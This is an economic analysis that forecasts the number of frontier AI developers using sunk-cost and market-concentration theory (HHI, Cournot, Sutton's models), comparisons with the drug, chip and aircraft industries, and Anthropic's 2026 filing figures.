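# Forecasting how concentrated frontier AI will be from the R&D costs of drugs, chips and aircraft

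## What is being forecast and how market concentration is measured

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. The few organisations that train one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier developers, unlike the many firms that adapt or resell their models. The number of frontier developers rises when newcomers find the money, chips and people to train a competitive model, and falls when some developers can no longer raise enough money to keep training frontier models. Forecasting this number requires working out which input will run short first, because that bottleneck limits how many organisations can take part.

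The most likely bottleneck is compute, the processing power of specialised chips, along with the capital to pay for it. Data or skilled people could also be the bottleneck. Which one it is affects who can enter the market. If it is capital, a rich government or an established technology company can enter by spending enough. If it is a few hundred researchers who know how to run a very large training project, a rival can appear whenever enough of them leave to start one.

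People who oversee AI have reasons to want market concentration both higher and lower. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described both sides in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023). With few developers, users may face high prices, regulators may fall under the influence of the firms they regulate, and much of the economy may depend on one flawed model. But a developer without close rivals is also under less pressure to release products early and skimp on safety research. In *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers, but still expected that economies of scale might concentrate the market later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also expressed unease, telling an interviewer that power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

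Lawmakers have a more practical reason to care, since they need to know which developers a rule will cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that rules based on a developer's size can miss small but important developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rules based on a fixed amount of training compute can come to cover many models. The EU's AI Act places duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Its median forecast is only 14 to 16 models a year for a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date.

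### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped write, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples, from which it gradually picks up broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

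Post-training then makes the raw model useful. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, using human judgment or, in areas like mathematics and code, automatic checks of whether the answer is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage needs less compute than pretraining and more labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the labour. For both stages, researchers run many experiments with designs, data mixtures and training settings, mostly at smaller scale, and many of them fail. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) includes repeated experimentation among the fixed costs that favour well-financed firms, along with chips, data centres, electricity, cooling and engineers' pay.

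The last stage is inference, or running the finished model to answer users' requests. Until recently, most gains in capability came from larger training runs. Newer "reasoning" models also work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute per request.

Data preparation, pretraining, post-training and experiments cost the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, while the cost of inference for customers grows with use. The distinction is whether the spending depends on sales. Reinforcement learning also involves running the model many times, but those runs belong with the first group because the developer pays for them before it has sold anything.

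The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure covers only one system, so it greatly understates the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's industry tracker, *Leading AI companies*.

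### Fixed, sunk and marginal cost

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells. OpenStax's *Costs in the Short Run*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives R&D and a chip factory as examples. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, calculated as the change in total cost divided by the change in output.

A hypothetical example shows why the combination matters for AI. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per answer to run. A developer that sells 10 billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents (ten cents of development and one of inference), while a rival that sells 100 billion has an average cost of two cents. Now suppose reasoning raises the cost of running the model to five cents per answer. The averages become 15 cents and six cents, so the smaller developer's average cost is 2.5 times its rival's, down from 5.5 times. Expensive inference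 therefore weakens the advantage of size, at least if the development cost stays the same, which in practice it has not.

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. The economist Robert Pindyck thinks people confuse fixed and sunk costs too often. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) reserves "fixed" for ongoing bills that end when the firm shuts down, such as executives' salaries. Textbooks use "fixed" for both kinds of cost, which is more convenient for AI. But Pindyck's distinction is important for entry, as a small example of his shows.

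A firm is considering entering a market that will last two years. Before entry costs, it expects to earn 11.1 in the first year. In the second year, it has an even chance of earning 44.4 if demand booms or nothing if demand collapses. Its expected profit over the two years is therefore 33.3. If entry requires one sunk payment, the firm will pay up to 33.3, or 16.7 per year. If entry instead requires an annual cost that the firm can stop paying, it will pay up to 22.2 per year, a third more, because there is an even chance that it will shut down and avoid the second payment.

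Uncertainty also deters entry. Suppose the sunk cost is exactly 33.3 and the firm may enter in either year. If it enters immediately, it breaks even on average. If it waits and enters only if demand booms, it makes 5.6 on average. By entering early it gives up that 5.6, which Pindyck counts as part of the sunk cost. An outside investor who is unsure what AI models will earn in two years is in much the same position, though waiting is less attractive in a field where latecomers have to catch up.

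The chip time a frontier developer uses in a training run is a sunk cost, because it leaves the developer with only a model that newer models will soon outclass. Chips that the developer owns are harder to classify. In Pindyck's account, airlines have low sunk costs because they can lease aircraft or resell them. A steel mill is harder to resell at a good price, because its owner will want to sell when steel prices are low and other steel companies also put a low value on it. AI chips could resemble either one. A developer that drops out because a rival has beaten it can probably rent or sell its chips to the winner at a decent price. If it drops out because demand for AI has disappointed everyone, other developers will put a low value on its chips too. Contracts that reserve computing capacity years ahead are also mostly sunk, unless the developer can transfer them to someone else.

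Developers also choose the size of much of this spending. A company may spend ten times as much on its next model to offer a better product than its rivals. Economists call sunk costs that firms choose in this way endogenous, and these costs are central to theories of how many firms a research-heavy market can support.

### Concentration ratios and the HHI

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The simplest measure is the four-firm concentration ratio, the combined share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

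Take an invented market in which six developers hold 35, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of sales. The four-firm ratio is 35 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 85 per cent. The HHI is

35² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5² = 1,225 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,300.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. This is the most useful form of the index for forecasting the number of firms. The market here has six developers, but it is as concentrated as one with about 4.3 equal-sized firms.

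The HHI squares each firm's market share to give large firms extra weight. OpenStax's *Corporate Mergers* compares two markets that both have a four-firm ratio of 80 per cent. In one, five firms hold 20 per cent each and the HHI is 2,000. In the other, one firm holds 77 per cent, 23 others hold 1 per cent each, and the HHI is 5,952.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American agencies generally regard a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and as highly concentrated above 1,800. These thresholds come from the government's 2023 merger guidelines, which Michael Franchak, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, has said help in judging AI deals, as Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*. The 2010 guidelines set the upper threshold at 2,500, so mixing the two versions can change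 how a market is classified. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for AI models, the HHI falls by 54 per cent in three years from 4,558 in early 2023, and the market moves from "highly" to "moderately" concentrated. But that fall leaves the index at about 2,090, which is still highly concentrated under the current guidelines.

A bigger problem is choosing what to measure shares of. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tries to put the whole AI supply chain on one HHI scale and reports three very different scores for the makers of AI models. Shares of usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, give about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. Developers' shares of 2025 model releases give around 490, or some twenty equal firms. Grouping the developers by country gives 5,539 for part of 2026, or fewer than two equal countries.

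None of these figures measures concentration at the frontier. The release figures cover 164 models in 2025, far too many for all of them to have been near the frontier, and they count every model equally, regardless of quality or use. OpenRouter is a single platform, so its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer or uses a consumer app. Akimitsu acknowledges this, describing the usage figure as a snapshot from one platform. The 1,150 figure is therefore not a measure of how concentrated frontier AI is.

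### Three counts of developers

Much of the disagreement over how many frontier developers there are comes from people counting different things.

The narrowest count includes only frontier firms, those whose best models are about as capable as any in existence. It changes with each major release and depends on how large a capability gap still counts as a tie. This is the count to use for questions about a race between the leaders or whether they could agree to slow down.

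A wider count includes every developer within a year of the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Z.ai therefore falls outside the narrow count but, at least in cybersecurity, well inside the wider one. Developers behind the frontier can save money through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but they cannot use it to overtake the leaders because it requires a stronger model to copy. The wider count is the relevant one for misuse, because a dangerous ability that only the leaders have today will soon belong to all of these developers.

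The last count covers the firms that earn most of the revenue. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese developers are thus much closer to the leaders in model capability than in revenue. Revenue is the right measure for studying prices and market power. It also affects the future of the narrow count, because it helps pay for the next generation of models.

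Published totals often don't fit neatly into any of the three. Korinek, writing for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), counted at least 14 companies in the field in October 2024. That count is useful for measuring how many companies were competing, but comparing it with a count of today's leaders would not show that most of the industry has disappeared.

### Forecasting from other industries

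One way to forecast the number of developers is to reason from the details of AI itself, such as the price of chips, the pace of research and the plans of each company. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view, and found that it tends to make people overconfident. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes a good example from a 2023 pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Anthropic was raising money at the time, so the forecast served its interests. Z.ai's lag of six or seven months is some evidence against the forecast, though the model generations it covered have barely begun.

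To take the outside view, a forecaster finds a class of comparable past cases (the reference class), looks at how they turned out, and judges where the new case belongs among them. Collins gives these steps in *The outside view*, following Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 2003 account. Bent Flyvbjerg, who developed the method for large construction projects, describes its origins in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The American Planning Association recommended the method to planners in 2005.

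Drugs, semiconductors, and aircraft with their engines are natural comparisons for frontier AI because their makers also spend very large sums on research before they know whether the product will sell. They have done so for decades, long enough to see how many firms survived, and the number differs by industry. Many large companies sell patented drugs, but only a few can make the most advanced chips, and two, Airbus and Boeing, build most of the world's large passenger jets.

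The method is easiest to abuse when choosing the reference class. Someone who fears an AI monopoly can pick aircraft, someone who wants regulators to relax can pick drugs, and both can cite real history. Forecasters call arguments over which class to use "reference class tennis". *Reference class forecasting*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the milder example of predicting how long a psychology textbook will take to write, where one could average all books, all textbooks, or only psychology textbooks. In an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist (2023), Kahneman said that no single answer exists and suggested taking more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree.

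The three industries do differ here, and three are too few to form a distribution. Planners who estimate the cost of a railway can look at many finished railways. Even in project planning, *Reference class forecasting*, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, finds that questions remain about the method's validity and limits. The three industries also weren't chosen at random. They come to mind because they are famous for expensive research, while industries where research was costly and dozens of firms stayed in business are easier to overlook.

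These industries can still help explain why some markets ended up with two firms and others with many. To avoid fitting the explanation to the outcome, an analyst should name the features that ought to matter before looking at the number of surviving firms. These features include how cheaply an imitator can catch up, whether buyers want many different products or only the best one, and how much of its investment a failed entrant could recover. Frontier AI may resemble a different industry on each of them.

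## Theory: how research costs limit the number of firms

A first estimate of how many firms a market can support requires only two numbers. F is the sunk cost of entering, which is the same for every firm. S is the total that customers spend over the period in which a firm has to earn F back. Suppose the firms sell identical products, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition.

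Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, solves this model for customers who spend the same total whatever the price. Each of N firms then charges N/(N − 1) times its marginal cost. With five firms, the price is 25 per cent above marginal cost, so a fifth of revenue remains after serving customers. In general, each firm has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of it, which gives it an operating profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) of S/N². Firms enter until that profit only just covers the cost of entry:

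S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F).

If customers spend $100 billion and entry costs $4 billion, the market supports five firms. Each sells $20 billion and makes an operating profit of $4 billion, which just covers the cost of entry. A sixth firm would cut each firm's operating profit to $2.8 billion, so all six would lose money. If customers' spending quadruples to $400 billion, the number of firms only doubles, to ten, because the new firms also push down margins. If the cost of entry also quadruples, to $16 billion, the number of firms returns to √(400/16) = 5.

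The same arithmetic works for firms of different sizes. In this model, a firm's margin equals its market share, so the industry's total operating profit is S times the HHI divided by 10,000. A market with an HHI of 2,000 therefore has 20 per cent of its sales available to pay for research.

The number of firms a market can support depends on how hard they compete on price. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices rather than quantities, customers always buy the cheapest product, and any firm can serve everyone. Two firms would undercut each other until the price reached marginal cost, and neither would recover any of its entry cost. Sheldon concludes that such a market supports only one firm, however large the market is. Tough price competition therefore leads to more concentration, because firms that expect it stay out.

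### When firms choose how much to spend

In the square-root formula, F is set by technology, like the price of the smallest efficient factory, but companies choose their research budgets. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton analyzed markets where firms can raise their own sunk costs to offer a better product. He wrote mainly about advertising, but the argument applies equally well to R&D.

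In Sutton's model, firms enter, choose a level of quality, and then compete as before. Customers buy whichever product gives the most quality per dollar. The cost of developing a product is proportional to its quality raised to the power β, so β measures how steeply costs climb. A product that is 10 per cent better costs 21 per cent more to develop if β is 2, and 46 per cent more if β is 4.

Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, goes through the derivation. Start with N firms that offer the same quality and each spend F. Let one of them offer v times the quality of the others. With Ellickson's result slightly rearranged, its market share becomes

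1 − (N − 1)/((N − 1)v + 1),

and its operating profit is S times the square of that share. When v is 1, the share is 1/N, as before. With five firms and a v of 1.1, the share rises from 20 to 26 per cent, and operating profit rises from 4 to 6.7 per cent of S. The number of firms follows in four steps:

1. Starting from equal quality, a small improvement raises the firm's operating profit at a rate of 2S(N − 1)²/N³, which is the slope of the profit formula at v = 1.
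2. The same improvement raises its development cost at a rate of βF, because a product with relative quality v costs F × v^β.
3. No firm wants to change its quality when these rates are equal, so 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF.
4. Free entry means that F = S/N². Substituting this into step 3 cancels S and leaves 2(N − 1)²/N = β.

Multiplying out the square and dividing by two gives

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

In this model, the number of firms no longer depends on market size or the price of research inputs. If the market grows tenfold, each firm spends ten times as much on research and the number of firms stays the same. If chips became ten times cheaper, developers would spend the same money on more chips, and no new firm could enter profitably. In the square-root formula, by contrast, a lower entry cost always brings in more firms.

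The table gives the results for three values of β, with research spending worked out for a market of $100 billion.

| β | Extra cost of 10% better quality | Extra quality from doubling the budget | Number of firms | Research spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 41% | 2.6 | $14.6 billion |
| 4 | 46% | 19% | 3.7 | $7.2 billion |
| 8 | 114% | 9% | 5.8 | $2.9 billion |

Since firms come in whole numbers, these markets would hold two, three and five firms.

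When R&D costs rise more steeply with quality, the market can hold more firms, because outspending rivals is less worthwhile. Suppose a market has five equal firms that are just breaking even. A 10 per cent lead in quality raises a firm's operating profit by 68 per cent. If β is 4, the lead raises its costs by only 46 per cent, so some firm will pursue it, the others will have to respond, and the market can't support all five. If β is 8, the lead raises its costs by 114 per cent, so no firm pursues it. The incentive is also weaker in more concentrated markets. The same lead raises operating profit by 27 per cent in a market of three firms and by only 10 per cent in a market of two, where each firm already has half the customers.

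AI developers have an unusually good idea of what extra spending will buy. Korinek and Vipra describe "scaling laws", which predict how a model's performance improves with training compute and so make large investments less uncertain. But these laws don't give β directly, because β depends on how much more customers will pay for a better model. A small gain on a benchmark could be worth a lot if it means the model can finish a job unaided.

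Real firms usually face both a minimum cost of entry and whatever they choose to spend on quality. Sheldon shows that the formula for N is then exact only in a special case, and otherwise gives the number of firms that the market approaches as it grows very large. While the market is small, no firm invests in extra quality and the square-root formula applies. Once the market passes a certain size, firms start investing in it, and the number of firms can even fall.

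In a worked example in Ford and Stern (2011), *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, the number of firms reaches a little over three before escalation begins, then drifts down towards 2.6. The price rises by about a tenth, but quality rises much faster, so customers get more for their money despite having fewer firms to choose from. A concentrated market therefore need not be bad for buyers, though the example leaves out the concerns about safety and political power that make people worry about concentration in AI.

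Ellickson tested the theory on American cities. Supermarkets compete by building larger stores with more products, while small grocers compete mostly on location. The four biggest supermarket firms held at least about 30 per cent of sales, however large the city. The equivalent minimum for small grocers fell below 10 per cent. Sutton's theory predicts this difference, and the comparison is cleaner than most comparisons between industries because both groups sell food in the same places.

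Ellickson also worked out how rivals respond to each other's spending. In Sutton's original model, if one firm raises its quality, its rivals' best reply near equilibrium is to spend slightly less, because Sutton assumed that customers spend a fixed share of their income on the product. When Ellickson allowed better quality to draw in money that customers would have spent elsewhere, the best reply was to spend more. AI looks closer to the second version, since people keep finding new uses for better models. If so, a big investment by one developer would prompt others to match it.

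### One market or many

Many research-heavy industries are collections of markets, and a breakthrough in one may not help in another. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), extends the single-market theory to these industries with two quantities, α and h. Roughly, α measures how much a firm can gain by outspending everyone else on R&D. The share of industry sales in the largest product segment is h, so h is 1 when the whole industry is one market.

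Suppose an industry has total sales of S, and its largest segment accounts for a share h of them. A challenger enters that segment and spends K times as much on R&D as the segment's biggest spender, whose budget is R. The challenger would then earn an operating profit equal to some fraction of the segment's sales, h × S. Let α be the highest value of that fraction divided by K, over all choices of K. In a stable industry, such an entry cannot be profitable, so R must be at least α × h × S. A firm that spends R on research must have sales of at least R to stay in business. The largest firm's share of the industry's sales must therefore be at least about α × h.

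Suppose that spending twice the largest existing research budget would earn a firm an operating profit worth 40 per cent of the segment's sales, and that no other multiple gives a higher ratio of profit to spending. Then α is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2. If the industry is one market, its largest firm must hold at least 20 per cent of sales. If the industry consists of ten equal segments, h is 0.1 and the floor is only 2 per cent, which rules out almost nothing, even if research is just as expensive as in the first industry.

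Marín and Siotis (2007), in *Innovation and Market Structure*, tested this on the chemical industry. They found strong support for the prediction that the floor rises with h in markets with high R&D, and that markets with little R&D have no such floor on the ratio of the largest firm's share to h. Neither quantity is easy to measure, and estimates for drugs, chips and aircraft depend on the details of each industry.

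For frontier AI, h looks high. Korinek and Vipra point out that the same model can edit text, plan a holiday, check code and give health advice, so one research programme serves many kinds of customer. But h may be lower than this suggests, because a developer that concentrates on coding or video might reach a level that a general model can't match without separate research. Such specialisation would also lower α, because a very large budget spent on a general model would win fewer of the specialist's customers.

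The floor sets only a minimum level of concentration. A floor of 20 per cent is consistent with five equal firms and also with a monopoly. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, makes this point about Sutton's work in general, noting that the minimum could be quite low and that a market can settle well above it. An argument that AI will end in a monopoly therefore needs a reason beyond the floor.

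### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that machine-learning applications can be natural monopolies because gathering data and training a system are expensive, using the system afterwards is cheap, and more users supply more data for improving it.

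Korinek and Vipra make this argument about foundation models, the large general models that can be adapted to many tasks. They argue that rapidly rising training costs are reducing the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, which creates "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They add that the market is also growing, and that nobody knows whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

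By one estimate, spending on compute for frontier systems has grown about 3.1-fold a year. If that growth continued and customers' spending stayed flat, a market with ten developers would, under the square-root formula, have room for about three after two years and one after four. Customers' spending would also have to grow 3.1-fold a year for the market to keep all ten.

There are two problems with forecasting a monopoly from this. One is that "natural monopoly" describes costs, which don't alone determine how many firms survive. In the five-firm example, one firm could have served everyone for a single $4 billion entry cost, so the other four duplicated $16 billion of spending. That market is a natural monopoly by the cost definition, but it has five firms because margins are high enough to cover all five entry costs. Most industries with large research costs would meet the definition for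 each product.

The other problem is that Korinek and Vipra treat rising training costs as outside developers' control. If Sutton is right, developers choose these costs because they expect a bigger market, so costs and expected sales rise together and the number of firms stays roughly constant. A 3.1-fold yearly rise in spending would then mostly reflect how much developers expect to earn. If sales fall short after developers have spent the money, the market will have too many firms for its size, and some will have to leave.

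Korinek and Vipra's stronger argument for monopoly is that AI speeds up AI research. A developer with better internal models can build the next one faster and pull further ahead. Sutton's model leaves this out, since all its firms face the same cost of quality, but its share formula gives a rough idea of the effect of a lasting lead. In a market of five, a firm whose product is twice as good as the others' would take 56 per cent of sales. Each rival's operating profit would fall by more than two-thirds, and rivals that had budgeted for an equal share would not cover their costs. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that how long the lead lasts depends on how quickly progress gets harder.

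Their paper also gives reasons to doubt that AI will follow search engines or social networks, where a price war ended with one or two winners. A ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. User data helps developers improve their models, but it isn't the main source of better quality. The paper cites work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can even favour firms that are behind, if each extra batch adds little. That weakens part of Narechania's argument too. Customers' reluctance to switch does favour the leader. But Korinek and Vipra's earlier count of 14 developers with models better than the original GPT-4 had risen to 16 by November 2024, so the market was clearly not moving towards monopoly at that point.

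### Does it matter that running a model is expensive?

The natural monopoly argument depends on cheap inference, which was a reasonable assumption for the chatbots of 2024 but is less so for reasoning models. Expensive inference narrows the gap in average cost between large and small developers, as in the earlier example, but the number of firms, √(S/F), doesn't depend directly on marginal cost. If the cost of answering a request doubles, every firm doubles its price, customers buy half as much, and operating profits stay the same. If customers instead spend less in total when prices rise, S shrinks and the market supports fewer firms.

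It matters whether a developer can improve quality by spending more on each request. Ellickson quotes the economist Richard Schmalensee, who said that Sutton's result needs rivalry that is "tough and focused on fixed outlays, not on per-unit price-cost margins". A developer with a weaker model can sometimes match a rival's answers by letting its model reason for longer, which costs more per answer but does not add to its sunk costs.

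Suppose that one of five equal firms spends less on training and makes up for it with answers that cost 10 per cent more. Customers care only about quality per dollar, so this has the same effect as a worse product. The firm's market share falls from 20 to about 14 per cent, and its operating profit falls by slightly more than half. The firm therefore gains only if it saves more than half of its research budget, which is possible when the last improvements in quality are the most expensive. There is also a limit to how far costlier answers can replace training, because the ability to reason well comes from post-training, which is itself a fixed cost.

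A shortage of chips makes room for more firms, including weaker ones that serve the customers the leaders turn away. Bertrand competition leads to monopoly only because each firm could serve the whole market if it won. A developer with enough chips for a quarter of all requests can't take everyone's customers by cutting its price, so its rivals don't have to follow it down to marginal cost. When firms commit to capacity before competing on price, the result under standard assumptions is the same as in Cournot competition. Firms would lose this protection if developers had more chips than they could use.

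Pricing in 2024 looked much closer to Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra calculated that users preferred the top-ranked model's answer to the runner-up's only 55 per cent of the time. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. OpenAI charged about $1 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) for text from GPT-4o, roughly what that text was thought to cost to produce. Sales at that price would have contributed almost nothing to the cost of training. Developers can accept this for a while if each hopes to be the only survivor, but prices that low can't cover the training costs of several developers indefinitely.

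Companies usually escape such a price war by selling differentiated products. If one company's customers want the best coding model and another's want privacy or a model that fits on a phone, each can charge more than its marginal cost without losing all its customers. Sheldon notes that differentiation lowers the minimum level of concentration and makes the outcome less predictable, because a few firms may cover every niche or a different firm may fill each one.

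### Imitation and the number of leaders

In Sutton's model, each firm has to pay for its own quality, but in AI a follower can learn from published research, hire people who have already solved a problem, or use distillation. The share formula extends to this case. If three leaders split a $100 billion market equally, each earns an operating profit of $11.1 billion. If a fourth firm then enters with a model that is 90 per cent as good, it takes 19 per cent of sales and earns an operating profit of $3.6 billion, while each leader's falls to $7.3 billion.

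If copying cost the newcomer $1 billion, it makes a large profit. If the leaders each spent $10 billion, they are now losing money, and either one of them leaves or they all cut their research. Cheap imitation can therefore increase the number of firms selling good models while reducing the number at the frontier. People who expect distillation to solve concentration are usually thinking of the number of firms selling good models.

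Gilbert's survey of research on innovation reports that innovators gain less when they can't keep out imitators, and that when anyone may use a discovery, more competitors usually mean a smaller reward for each. Patents keep imitators out in some industries, but AI developers mostly rely on secrecy and on being early. Their reward therefore depends on how many months it takes a follower to develop a model that is good enough for most customers.

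### How long a market can stay too crowded

The formulas for N describe a market after firms have adjusted. A market can hold more than N firms for some time, but they can't all cover their costs. Sheldon says firms in such a market will merge or leave as their plants wear out, rather than pay to replace them.

He suggests, tentatively, that genetically modified crops went through this. In the 1980s, many small start-ups did basic research. In the 1990s, a company needed useful genes, a way to insert them and high-quality seed lines, so the cost of taking part jumped, and large companies bought up the start-ups. After 1998, six firms ran more than 80 per cent of American field trials of these crops. Korinek and Vipra saw the start of something similar in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and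 Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the realisation that the market could support fewer and fewer developers played an important part in these deals.

Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found that the number of producers rose with the ratio of sunk to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A company that has already paid for its plant will keep operating it as long as the price covers the running costs. In AI, this applies best to a follower that keeps selling a model it has already trained. A frontier developer has to pay for a new model every few months, so it has many more occasions to quit.

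Some developers don't need to cover their costs from AI. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising. A government that wants its own model could also fund it from other revenue. Sutton's free-entry condition, in which firms leave when they lose money, doesn't apply to either, so a market could have more frontier developers than the theory allows for as long as someone is willing to cover the losses.

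For the same reason, none of these formulas predicts when the market will settle at the number of firms it gives. Korinek and Vipra note that price wars among digital platforms often lasted years, with heavy losses, before most of the companies gave up. The formulas also don't predict which firms will survive, because the firms in Sutton's model are identical. A result of 3.7 means that three developers would remain, but it doesn't show which three.

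## Company accounts: what a frontier developer spends money on

The theory of market size depends on how much developers spend before they sell anything and how that compares with their revenue. Until recently, outsiders had to estimate both from leaks. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, it added results for July to September. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes the S-1 as the public's first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. Auditors have checked the annual figures, but not yet those for 2026.

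### Anthropic's spending in 2026

The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research page that restates the filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The January to March row is the first half minus the second quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | All operating expenses | Operating profit |
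|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% | 6.4 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | 17.5 | −0.6 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 18.8 | 57% | 34.5 | −1.3 |

Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in every quarter. In the first nine months of 2025, the company spent $4.4 billion on them and had $2.5 billion of revenue, so it spent $1.72 on compute per dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 57 cents, because its revenue had grown thirteenfold while its compute spending had more than quadrupled.

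Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the spring and was losing money again by the summer. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it gave investors two main reasons for the loss. It had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge, unrelated to the cost of building models, for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares.

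In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) puts the average cost of an employee in the third quarter at $106,920 a month, or almost $1.3 million a year, for roughly 5,300 people. The $1.7 billion total was a tenth of operating expenses, and Anthropic spent $5.80 on compute for every dollar of pay.

Much of that pay was probably in shares. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock pay and non-cash donations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this profit was 15 per cent of third-quarter revenue, which is about $2.5 billion. The difference between that and the actual loss is $3.1 billion. Subtracting the donation charge leaves about $1.1 billion, roughly the most that stock pay can have been. If the $1.7 billion includes stock, as such figures usually do, up to two-thirds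 of pay cost Anthropic no cash. A newcomer can only save cash this way if its recruits expect its shares to be worth something.

Compute, pay and the donation charge account for all but about $4 billion of the quarter's expenses. Some of the remainder may go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bring in more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly criticise Anthropic for not disclosing what it pays these companies. If the payments rise with sales, they are a variable cost, and Anthropic gains less from its size than one would estimate from its compute bill alone.

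Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104.0 billion, but it is a poor guide to the cost of competing. About $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which are mostly loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed these investors. Under accounting rules, Anthropic records that increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Operating expenses are a better starting point for comparing developers.

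### OpenAI and the growth of spending

The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2025 and earned $4.3 billion in revenue, or $1.56 of R&D for every dollar of revenue. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $1.72, which covers compute for customers as well as research but leaves out researchers' pay. Both companies were spending far more than they could recover from the models they were then selling. Google and Meta are harder to compare because they report their AI spending within the accounts of much larger businesses.

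In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. If both growth rates held, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in about two and a half years if it started with half of OpenAI's budget. Anthropic's supply of chips grew more slowly than its spending, however, because it paid a premium for half of its third-quarter compute.

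When spending grows this fast, most of it is recent. If a company's compute spending quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of its total to date, or two-thirds if spending triples. A newcomer that skipped the early years has therefore avoided only a small part of the total cost. It lacks the experience gained in those years, which may be harder to buy, but its main financial barrier is the cost of the coming year.

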